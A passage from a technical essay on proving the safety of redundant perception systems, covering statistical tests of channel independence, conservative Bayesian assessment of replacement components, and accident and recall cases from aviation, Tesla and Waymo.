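Gleirscher and colleagues present this as an alternative to simple random testing, which they reject because it needs too many pictures, but it is doubtful that their method needs fewer. If the missing kind makes up one obstacle in 100,000, it takes about 300,000 draws to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, the same number that the zero-failure rule requires. Testers also can't draw a kind of obstacle that isn't in the collection.

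This weakness hardly matters for the final figure. A few thousand representative pictures are enough to check a miss rate of 4 per cent. If all six channels failed independently, each could miss one obstacle in ten and the train would still just meet the target. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the channels fail independently.

The proposed independence test uses a separate program to identify, for each picture, the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are not, Gleirscher and colleagues infer, without counting joint misses, that the channels also miss obstacles independently.

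That inference seems weak. Two channels may use different features of a person, such as the outline of the legs and the shape of the head, and still both fail when the person wears dark clothes at dusk. Two good channels will often rely on the same pixels because that is where the obstacle is, so the test could reject a pair that rarely fails together. A chi-squared test on the misses themselves would be more informative, and at a miss rate of 4 per cent it would need a feasible number of pictures.

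Even if each module passed its own tests, that would not prove that the three modules fail independently. The paper assumes that they do, provided they have differently trained networks and different image-processing software. At two demands a day, the target allows all three modules to miss about one obstacle in 830,000. If the other two modules also missed just one in 1,000 of the obstacles that one module misses, the train would miss more obstacles than the target allows. The letter networks of Gottschalk and colleagues shared more than half of their errors, even after training on separate data.

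The paper treats bad weather as a common cause. According to the paper, fog, snow or a sandstorm makes the images blank or noisy, so at least one channel should recognize the condition and stop the train. Low sun that hides a person but leaves the rest of the picture intact would probably not trigger this response.

The complete set is easier to test directly than a car. By the zero-failure rule, it would have to detect about 2.5 million obstacles without a miss, far fewer than 1.5 trillion frames. Finding obstacles that represent those on real tracks is harder. Even if both of a train's daily demands were obstacles, 1,000 trains would need nearly three and a half years to encounter that many. Staging obstacles would be quicker, but the people who stage them may leave out the kinds that all six channels miss.

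### Estimating error rates without ground truth

Labelling accounts for much of the cost of these tests. In *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019) estimate each sensor's error rates without ground-truth labels, using the pattern of agreement and disagreement between redundant sensors.

In a simplified example, sensors A and B raise no false alarms and each detect 900 obstacles, 810 of which are the same. B has therefore found 90 per cent of the obstacles that A found. If B does equally well on the obstacles that A missed, its 900 detections are 90 per cent of all obstacles, so there were 1,000 in total and both sensors missed 10.

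Because real sensors also raise false alarms, the actual method uses a statistical model. The method records which sensors report an object in a limited area around the car at each moment. Three sensors can produce eight combinations of reports, and because the frequencies of these combinations add up to 100 per cent, only seven of them are independent. If the sensors err independently, there are also seven unknowns: how often an object is present, and each sensor's detection rate and false alarm rate. All seven frequencies are therefore needed to estimate these unknowns, which leaves none for estimating shared errors. Five sensors give 31 independent frequencies for 11 unknowns, which is enough to model some dependence between errors.

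In their 2018 overview, Berk and colleagues reported that the method's estimates came close to the true rates on simulated data. They stressed that the method finds the correct rates only if the model adequately describes the dependence between sensors.

Results on real data were worse. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) compares estimates for five sensors with overlapping fields of view against ground truth from a high-resolution lidar and human labelling. The estimates had the right order of magnitude but did not match the labelled rates exactly. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, used recordings published by Waymo. They could get close to the true rates, but the estimates were not robust to changes in the method's parameters.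 This is a serious limitation in practice, because an engineer without labels cannot check which parameters gave the right answer.

Shared errors are a more basic problem. Suppose the example with sensors A and B included another 50 obstacles, all people in dark clothes whom neither sensor can detect. The recordings and the estimates would be the same.

| | Estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 1,000 | 1,050 |
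| Missed by each sensor | 10% | 14% |
| Missed by both | 1% | 5.7% |

The estimate for each sensor is tolerable, but the figure that matters for redundancy is too low by a factor of nearly six. Adding sensors helps only if at least one of them detects these people. If none does, telling a shared miss from an empty road requires an assumption about dependence between the sensors.

The method is therefore better suited to tracking individual sensors than to proving a redundant set safe. A manufacturer could apply it to data from a whole fleet, which covers far more situations than a test drive, to notice when one sensor type gets worse. To measure how often all sensors miss the same obstacle, people still have to label a representative sample of scenes, including those where every sensor reported an empty road.

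### What failure-free operation can show

Better statistics cannot make up for the missing data. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no earlier knowledge of a program can conclude after it has run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it runs for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

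After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. An observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours, or 114,000 years of running a single copy, to give the program an even chance of lasting another billion. An observer who starts with a strong belief in the program can conclude more, but most of the final confidence then comes from that belief, which needs its own evidence.

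Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten the test much. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose faults engineers removed during testing. After 40 failures, the total running time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Common faults show up early, so later repairs remove rarer ones and each improves reliability less. Repairing a fault or retraining a perception network can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can give confidence that it hasn't.

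They also considered redundant programs, and anticipated what Gottschalk and colleagues later calculated. Measuring the dependence between two versions from their operation requires testing the whole system as a black box. Inferring it from earlier projects is not much better. If ten earlier pairs all had a low enough dependence, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next pair does too is 11/12, or about 92 per cent. An 8 per cent chance of a badly dependent pair is far too high when the safety target assumes a joint failure probability of one in many millions.

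Combining such evidence with a long failure-free test raises confidence somewhat, but in their judgement not by the several orders of magnitude needed. They suggest designing the surroundings so that no computer needs such a low failure rate. British guidelines for nuclear power at the time did not accept any claim that safety-critical software had a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴. Testing can demonstrate a probability of 10⁻⁴ with 30,000 representative demands and no failures. For a driverless train, fences along the line could provide the rest of the risk reduction, even if the channels fail together.

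## How far the old component's record supports its replacement

A new component starts with no record of failure-free operation, however long its predecessor's was. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) point out in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. They consider this too strict. Small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability, so its earlier record remains relevant, but it is hard to say how relevant.

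### Stating only defensible beliefs

Bayesian inference can combine the old component's record with new tests of its replacement. The assessor starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how likely each possible failure probability is, and updates it with the test results. If the tests produce no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Assessors rarely have evidence for the prior's exact shape, and if they choose one for mathematical convenience, they may add optimistic assumptions without noticing.

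*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the approach now known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only beliefs they can defend, such as 90 per cent confidence that a component fails on at most one demand in 10,000. Infinitely many priors fit this statement, and the method finds the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion after the tests.

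The worst prior usually puts all the probability on a few points. If the assessor wants the component's expected failure probability, the worst prior here puts 90 per cent on exactly one in 10,000 and the other 10 per cent on a value high enough to raise that expectation substantially but low enough for the component to have a fair chance of passing the tests. Nobody has to believe this prior. Because it is the worst one that fits the stated beliefs, a claim that holds for it also holds for every other prior that fits them.

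### A new component that is probably no worse

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, apply the method to replacements. Their central belief is

P(new ≤ old) = c

where "new" and "old" are the two components' probabilities of failure on demand, and c is the assessor's confidence that the replacement is no worse. Suppose the old component's probability of failure, p, is known exactly. With probability c, the new component fails with a probability of at most p. With probability 1 − c it is worse, and since the assessor has not stated how much worse it could be, the worst case is that it fails on every demand. Its expected probability of failure is therefore at most

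c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c

With p = 10⁻⁴ and c = 0.9, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the new component is at least as good as the old one, but can only guarantee that its expected failure probability is at most about 0.1, a thousand times that of the old component.

A few tests of the new component greatly improve this figure, because a component that fails on every demand would fail the first test. The table shows the worst case after failure-free tests, calculated with their method for the same p and c.

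| Failure-free tests | Worst-case expected probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.0038 |
| 100 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 0.00014 |
| 10,000 | 0.000104 |

However many tests the new component passes, the worst case never falls below 0.0001, because even an assessor who is certain that the new component is no worse than the old one has not ruled out that the two are equally good. The old record can therefore support a claim that the replacement is as good as its predecessor, but if a perception component is being replaced because it misses its safety bound, the replacement has to be better.

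### Knowing more about the old component

In practice, assessors do not know p exactly. Littlewood and colleagues worked through several states of knowledge, using illustrative numbers. In the table, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the new component is no worse than the old one.

| Knowledge of the old component | After 1,000 failure-free tests | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% confidence that it fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.001 |
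| The same, and 50% confidence that it never fails | 0.00036 | 0.000037 |
| The same, and 95% confidence that it never fails | 0.000061 | 0.0000061 |
| A complete distribution with a mean of about 0.001 | 0.00067 | 0.00026 |

With only a confidence bound, the worst case again cannot improve beyond the bound. Some confidence that the old component never fails can remove this limit, because a replacement that is no worse than a perfect component must be perfect too. This helps only if that confidence and the confidence that the replacement is no worse than the old component add up to more than 100 per cent. An assessor might defend a belief in perfection for a simple hard-wired protection system, but not for a network that recognizes pedestrians.

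A complete distribution also helps, because it includes the chance that the old component is much better than its average. In the table's example, the worst case can fall to about 0.0001, the value that the old component has a 10 per cent chance of beating.

### Why the old distribution is an optimistic prior

An assessor who is certain that the new component is no worse than the old one might reuse the old component's distribution as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this is optimistic once the new component has passed some tests, even though it seems cautious.

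Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old component is equally likely to fail on one demand in 100 or on one in 100,000. If the assessor uses these odds for the new component, 1,000 failure-free tests practically rule out the worse rate, and the expected probability of failure drops to about 0.00001. But the new component may be only a modest improvement on a bad predecessor, failing on one demand in 1,000. Testing is much less likely to expose such a component, which has a 37 per cent chance of passing all 1,000 tests. If the assessor replaces one in 100 with one in 1,000 and keeps the odds equal, the expected probability of failure after the same tests is about 0.00028, or about 27 times as high.

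The gap was smaller in an example that Littlewood and colleagues calculated with a smooth distribution. After 100,000 failure-free tests, the worst case was 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, while reusing the old distribution gives about 0.9 × 10⁻⁵. A safety claim that reuses the old distribution could therefore be too optimistic by a factor of about three, even when the assessor is right that the new component is no worse.

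### New versions of a self-driving car

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extend the method to self-driving cars. They calculate how confident an assessor can be that the rate of fatal events is below a limit, instead of the rate's expected value. The two calculations have different worst priors, and they warn that using one calculation's worst prior in the other produces optimistic results.

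The limit in the example is the 2013 rate for American drivers, about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. Before road testing, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the old version is 100 times safer than that. Given this belief, the old version must drive 69 million miles without a fatality for the assessor to be 95 per cent confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The zero-failure rule, which uses no prior belief, requires 275 million miles.

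The maker then installs a new version. The number of miles the new version must drive to reach the same confidence depends strongly on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a fatality |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

At 80 per cent confidence, the new version needs far more miles than the old one did, because the assessor's belief in the design goal applied only to the old version. The old record reduces that requirement only modestly. By their formula, the new version needs about 194 million miles if the old one has driven none, and about 160 million with the most favourable old record possible. If the assessor can defend the same 90 per cent belief for the new version, it is better to ignore the old record and start again with 69 million miles.

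A longer record for the old version can count against the new one. At 99 per cent confidence, the formula requires no further driving if the old version has covered between about 93 million and 14 billion miles. Above 14 billion miles, the required driving rises again. The assessor has not ruled out that the remaining 1 per cent of doubt lies entirely in the case where the old version is extremely safe and the new one falls short. A very long flawless record makes this case more likely because it is strong evidence that the old version is extremely safe.

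This effect disappears if the assessor can defend a stronger belief, that the new version is no worse with probability c whatever the old version's true failure probability. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) calls this unconditional improvement. Under this belief, more failure-free driving by the old version always helps, but no amount of it can raise the guaranteed confidence in the new version above c until the new version itself has been tested.

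### Where the confidence could come from

Adding a safety channel is the clearest case for unconditional improvement. If an independent second detector can also trigger the brakes, the car misses an obstacle only if the old detector would have missed it too. Salako and colleagues consider very high confidence in improvement reasonable here, with some doubt because added safety equipment has occasionally made systems less safe. The old detector's record therefore carries over much more easily when engineers add a channel than when they replace one, but only for missed detections, because the second detector adds its own false alarms.

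Removing a known defect can also justify the stronger belief, though the remaining doubt should reflect how often similar repairs have made things worse. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that c = 0.5 would be a cautious value for bug fixes, since programmers' fixes help more often than they do harm. A value that low is of little use to an assessor, because it makes the worst-case expected probability of failure before testing about 0.5.

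If a new network was built by a better method, the assessor can justify only the weaker belief. Networks built by that method are usually better than those built by the old one, but this one may be unusually poor, or its predecessor may have been unusually good. Many replacement perception components are of this kind. Retraining on the images that the old network got wrong is closer to a repair, but it causes negative flips, which are a reason for doubt.

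A replacement can also beat the old component on its own specification and still make the whole system worse. For example, a new detector might find more cyclists but report them under a label that the planning software ignores. The confidence c has to account for this possibility too.

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on c. A developer might be able to estimate it from the record of its earlier updates. If ten earlier updates were all no worse than their predecessors, they would justify a c of about 92 per cent, according to a calculation that Littlewood and Strigini made for pairs of programs. Justifying 99 per cent would take 98 such updates. The developer would also have to know that each update was no worse, which is difficult to establish when failures are rare.

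Running both components on the same labelled demands gives more direct evidence. The Norwegian comparison of two versions of a mammography program supports a value of c close to 1 for cancers found at screening, but for interval cancers the evidence for and against such a value is about even. An assessor may therefore need a separate c for each kind of error, and may have the least data on the errors that matter most.

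### The same component in a new environment

The mathematics also applies when the component stays the same and its surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. The assessor is 80 per cent confident that the car fails in at most one traffic scenario in 10,000 in either season, and 90 per cent confident that it fails no more often in summer than in winter. The requirement is at most one failure in 1,000 scenarios.

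After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor can be at least 84.4 per cent confident that the car meets this target in summer. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that minimum to 89.9 per cent, about as much as 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would. More winter driving would add little, because the assessor's stated beliefs limit how high the confidence can go.

This exchange rate does not apply to new software, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave to future work. The rate depends on their 90 per cent confidence that summer is no worse than winter. They base that figure on the fall in the share of adverse scenarios from 14 per cent in winter to 9 per cent in summer, but do not calculate it from those shares. If the car had particular trouble with cyclists, who are more common in summer, fewer adverse scenarios would be poor evidence that summer is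 no worse. Littlewood and colleagues give Ariane 5 as an example of a mistaken belief that a new environment was no more demanding than the old one.

### Tests that repeat each other

All these calculations assume that test results are independent. A car that drives the same road every day in good weather may meet practically the same demand thousands of times. Salako and Zhao allow for this in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), using a model in which each result can depend on the one before. Besides the probability of failure, the model has a parameter λ, the probability that a test fails if the previous one did. If λ equals the probability of failure, the tests are independent. If λ is 1, every test repeats the result of the first, so a component that fails on one demand in 10,000 has a 99.99 per cent chance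 of passing any number of tests.

The table gives a simplified example of how much a small doubt matters. The assessor is 75 per cent confident that the component fails on at most one demand in 100,000 and wants to show that it meets a target of at most one in 10,000. In the last column, the assessor allows a 5 per cent chance that the component misses the target and the tests merely repeat each other.

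| Failure-free tests | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Confidence with 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 36,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 85% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | below 0.1% |

The fall at the end follows from the stated beliefs, absurd as it looks. A component that fails on one demand in 100,000 should fail about ten times in a million independent tests. If it never does, the better explanation is that the tests were all alike. If the beliefs allowed for a perfect component, that would be another explanation, and confidence would level off instead of collapsing.

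A few failures can therefore justify more confidence than none. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao show that confidence can eventually approach 100 per cent after some failures, because isolated failures among many successes are evidence that the tests do not simply repeat each other. Each failure still adds considerably to the testing needed. An easier precaution is to vary the routes, weather and traffic, and to investigate any suspiciously perfect record before counting it as evidence.

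### After a failure

When a component fails during testing, engineers may fix it and start counting again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work that found it more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing.

Suppose an assessor wants a 99 per cent chance that the next 46 demands all succeed, and starts with a prior in which every failure probability is equally likely. The component then has to pass 4,602 tests. If it fails on the 1,000th and the count restarts after the fix, it needs 5,602 tests in total. If the failure stays in the count, it needs 9,229.

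Salako and Muhammad repeated the calculation for an assessor who states only a few features of that prior and assumes the worst case for the rest. The number of tests required rose to between 39,000 and 47,000 if none failed, and to between 52,000 and 63,000 if one did. Most of the apparent evidence had therefore come from the fully specified prior.

The detail in which failures are logged also matters. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), Salako and Muhammad compare logs that distinguish missed detections from false alarms with logs that record only that something went wrong. The two kinds of log support the same claims if nothing has failed, but different claims after a single failure. In one example, the component failed once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. To regain 95 per cent confidence, an assessor who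 knew the type of failure needed about 10¹³ further correct decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who did not.

Knowing that the failure was a missed detection weakens the claim, because the assessor has to consider that a component good enough to meet its target might rarely miss anything and make nearly all its errors as false alarms. Such a component would be very unlikely to miss a detection, so the failure is strong evidence for a bad one. An assessor with only a total count can't tell the error types apart and reaches a more optimistic conclusion. If the log doesn't record the types, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination and using the worst. The factor of a thousand depends on their illustrative assumptions about how rare each type of error can be, so it may not apply to a real detector.

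Even a detailed log is reliable only if someone has judged each outcome correctly. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability*, a version of the 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues, assumes in one example that whoever checks the tests recognizes every failure. On the road, a car may fail to detect a pedestrian but pass without hitting them, and nobody may notice. If the car brakes, someone has to work out what would have happened otherwise before recording the braking as correct or as a false alarm. A record of 100,000 demands without a known failure may therefore include several unnoticed failures, and a replacement that is "no worse" may share them.

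## Accident investigations and fleet records

Redundant sensors have failed together in service, and aviation investigators have reconstructed several of these failures almost second by second. These sensors measure a speed or an angle without recognizing anything, so gaps in training data cannot make them fail. But engineers combine their readings with much the same voting rules they would use for cameras or lidars, and one cause can disable several sensors at once. There are far more cases involving road vehicles, but much less public information about each.

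### Three iced airspeed probes

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. Aircraft measure airspeed with Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that register the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three, each with its own heating controller and speed calculation. In its 2012 final report, the French accident investigation bureau, BEA, describes the three systems as functioning independently.

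The flight control computers normally use the median of the three speeds. If one speed deviates too far from the others, the computers reject it and average the other two. If those two then disagree, the computers reject both and switch to a control mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.

These rules work well when one probe is bad, but on flight 447 ice crystals probably blocked all three. At high altitude, crystals bounce off the outside of a probe, but some enter the tube. If they arrive faster than the heater can melt them, they block the tube, and the calculated speed drops. The heating controllers had not malfunctioned, but according to the BEA, large quantities of crystals can exceed the conditions for which a probe is qualified.

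The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. A summary of the case, *A332, en-route, Atlantic Ocean, 2009*, reports that the left display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 and the right display for up to 61. The last figure is an upper limit because the flight recorder did not store the right display's speed.

All three airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the autopilot had disconnected and the copilot at the controls had pulled the nose up. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection. The BEA listed the inconsistent airspeed readings first among the causes, followed by the crew's responses, including their failure to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the relevant procedure. The designers had relied on the pilots as the last backup, and the pilots had to take over at night,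 with wrong speeds on their displays and less automatic protection than usual.

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. It then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. On the A330, the warning depends on sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The computers ignore these sensors when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, because they could trigger false alarms in so little airflow. The warning therefore also depended on the measured speeds, which the stall brought below the limit.

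Airbus and Air France had known of the probes' weakness. AVweb reports that they began fitting new ones on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. The European regulator, EASA, had studied earlier icing events and confirmed that they were serious, but had decided not to make the change compulsory. At the end of August 2009, it ordered airlines to remove the old Thales model and use Goodrich probes for at least two of the three on each aircraft. The directive cited service reports suggesting that aircraft with Thales probes were more susceptible to bad weather.

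The evidence was therefore a comparison of fleets. It was a fairly good comparison, since the aircraft were of the same family and flew in the same kinds of weather. It supports the claim that the new probes ice up less often, but not that they fail independently, because all three probes are still heated tubes in the same air. Enough ice crystals to block one Goodrich probe can probably block the other too.

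### Two frozen sensors that outvoted a working one

Six months before the Atlantic crash, on 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 of XL Airways Germany crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. The aircraft was due to go back to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the crew were checking its systems. *Hands across the sea* (2011), a paper by BEA investigators, describes how the crew lost control while demonstrating the aircraft's stall protection.

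The A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors. According to a Flight Safety Foundation summary, water got into at least two of them when workers rinsed dust off the aircraft without properly shielding the sensors. The water froze during the flight. BEA found that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet.

Two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors had stuck at an ordinary cruising angle. When the pilots slowed the aircraft to trigger its low-speed protection, the third sensor measured the rising angle correctly, but the computers treated it as faulty because the other two agreed with each other. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* reports that the two blocked sensors left the protection inoperative. The crew did not know this and kept slowing down at a fairly low altitude.

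This failure was harder to detect than the one over the Atlantic. The computers stopped relying on the iced probes because their speed readings differed, but they kept using the two frozen angle sensors, whose readings were steady, plausible and matched each other. Comparing each sensor with its own recent readings might have helped, because a working sensor should not stay at exactly the same angle while the aircraft slows down.

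A different voting rule can also reduce the danger. The A330's stall warning uses the highest angle of attack from any valid sensor, which is close to an any-channel rule. This rule helps only if the computers have not already rejected the working sensor.

The investigators' findings suggest remedies outside the sensors. Flight Safety Foundation lists the careless rinsing and the crew's lack of training for check flights among the contributing factors. Shielding the sensors during washing removes the cause of this particular failure, and doing such checks at a higher altitude gives pilots room to recover. The reconstruction is enough to show, without statistics, that both measures would have helped. But neither changes how the system votes among the sensors, so any other fault that stops two of them at similar angles could still defeat the vote.

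### One sensor, and a comparison with the second

The Boeing 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but its MCAS control function originally used only one at a time. MCAS pushes the nose down when the measured angle is too high. Wrong readings activated it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

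Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains why a single sensor had seemed acceptable. The safety analysis had put an MCAS malfunction below the category "hazardous", and Boeing had used single sensors for functions in that category on other aircraft without ill effects. The analysts had set too lenient a safety bound, which led to the lack of redundancy. The good record on other aircraft did not show that MCAS was equally harmless.

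The FAA, the American aviation regulator, required several changes before the 737 MAX could carry passengers again. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists new software for the flight control computers and an alert that tells pilots when the two sensors disagree by more than a certain amount. The central change, as summarized by the training company Sassofia, is that the software now compares readings from both sensors before it activates MCAS.

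In effect, both sensors must now agree before MCAS activates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each sensor gives a dangerously high reading on one flight in 100,000, with a correlation of 0.01 between the two. The old design would activate MCAS wrongly on one flight in 100,000, and the new one on about one in 10 million. However, the new design also makes MCAS unavailable whenever only one sensor is wrong, which happens on about two flights in 100,000. This loss is acceptable for a function that pilots can do without, but not for a car's emergency brakes.

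FAA (2020) concluded that the changes to the design, the crew procedures and the maintenance procedures dealt with the safety issues behind both accidents. *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) summarizes EASA's own extended design review and the conditions it set. The FAA decided before any airline had carried passengers with the new software, and EASA decided only weeks after the first such flights, so neither had much of a service record. Both relied on analysis and tests of a known mechanism. That is a reasonable basis for approving software that compares two readings, because engineers can work out in advance what it will do with any pair of readings, which they cannot do for a network that recognizes pedestrians.

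### Tesla's change to cameras alone

In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar from its cars and rely on cameras alone. From 2022 it also left out the ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances and help mainly with parking. Removing radar matters more for driving at speed, especially for what Tesla calls Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers and brakes while the driver supervises.

According to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) by NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, Tesla introduced a "degradation detection system" when it began removing radar. The system is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the camera images and warn the driver. Tesla thus gave up a second kind of sensor and relied more heavily on the driver as the second channel.

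The driver is a weak backup under these conditions. Eyes use visible light, as cameras do, so low sun and fog affect both. The driver also has to be watching the road, and a warning is of little use if it comes too late.

NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four crashes, and later identified five more. One of the nine killed a person. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In those crashes, the perception component missed an obstacle and the monitor failed to warn that it might.

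Tesla began to develop an update to the monitor in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash. Its own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. This is weak evidence that the update fixed the problem, because it might not have prevented those three crashes, and the other six would remain even if it had. With only nine cases, the true share of such crashes that the update could affect may be anywhere from about 7 to 70 per cent. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had installed the update or in which cars.

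That month, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) calls this the last investigative step before the agency decides how to proceed. The investigation was still open in early December 2026.

Tesla had already handed over the document mentioned in Electrek's title. In a July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA calls the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and demands all related messages, test records and safety assessments. The title suggests a case for radar, but it provides no measurements, and NHTSA's letter does not describe the document's contents.

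The rest of the letter is almost a list of the evidence that an engineer would want before accepting such a replacement. NHTSA asks Tesla for:

- tests in reduced visibility from before and after the change to cameras alone, and any comparison between versions
- the distance at which each sensor detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare
- the monitor's counts of correct warnings, false alarms and misses
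- the expected and actual reduction in crashes for each update
- the distance driven each month with FSD and without it

NHTSA also wants to know what Tesla means by "regressions", a term it often uses in its internal documents. In software engineering, a regression is usually something that worked before an update and fails after it, much like a negative flip. If Tesla uses the term this way, it may have records of the errors that its replacements introduced.

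NHTSA also asks two questions about the balance between missed detections and false alarms. The first is which updates since April 2023 were meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they led to more missed detections. The second is why Tesla changed the monitor's alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A gentler alert makes false alarms less annoying but may slow drivers' response to real ones.

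### From nine crashes to a rate

Calculating a crash rate from the nine cases requires knowing how far the cars drove in similar conditions. The rate would be one crash per 1.1 million km if they drove 10 million km with FSD in glare, fog and dust, but one per 11 million km if they drove 100 million. Even if the distance were known exactly, the rate would be uncertain, because nine observed crashes are compatible with a long-run average of between four and 17 over the same distance.

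The count of nine crashes is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. The count also includes only crashes in which FSD was active at some point during the crash or in the 15 seconds before it.

Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified further cases in American federal records in November, but because of redactions, the public knows less about them than the regulator does. A crash that happened with FSD or Tesla's older Autopilot engaged was not necessarily caused by a perception failure.

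Tesla publishes its own statistics and has repeatedly said that FSD is far safer than human driving. In a June 2026 letter about a Reuters investigation, the office of Senator Markey (2026), a critic of the company, calls the analysis behind this claim weak and misleading. Even a sound comparison of FSD with human drivers would not show how radar affects safety, which requires comparing the same cars and software with and without radar.

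### Waymo's sensors and crash record

Waymo's robotaxis drive without anyone at the wheel. The company says the fifth generation of its system has 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars, and the sixth has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Waymo has removed more than half of the cameras but kept all three kinds of sensor. Cameras on the same car share many causes of failure, so redundancy may have fallen much less than the camera count, especially if the new cameras are better.

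Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Such a large difference would be hard to explain by easier routes alone. If the figure is right, it is good evidence that the complete system is safer than human drivers where it operates. But it does not show how much of the benefit comes from lidar, better software, or the cars never driving drunk or tired.

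A crash rate also leaves out errors that don't end in a crash. Rivers reports that Waymo's cars entered closed lanes in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and in three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have raised the rate of serious crashes. But California's motor vehicle department considered such incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety", because people work in those lanes, and banned the cars from the state's freeways.

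### The robotaxi recalls of 2026

American companies that find a safety defect must file a recall report with NHTSA, even if the remedy is a software update. The robotaxi recalls of 2026 show that apparent perception failures often have another cause or an unclear one.

| Recall | Vehicles | Failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, May | 3,791 | Slows for a flooded lane but may not stop | Limits on where the cars drive, while Waymo develops a repair |
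| Waymo, June | 3,871 | Enters freeway construction zones | Software update |
| Zoox, July | 105 | May not detect heavy smoke | Software update |
| Waymo, November | 4,488 | Enters closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, while Waymo develops a repair |
| Waymo, November | 4,488 | Does not stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update |

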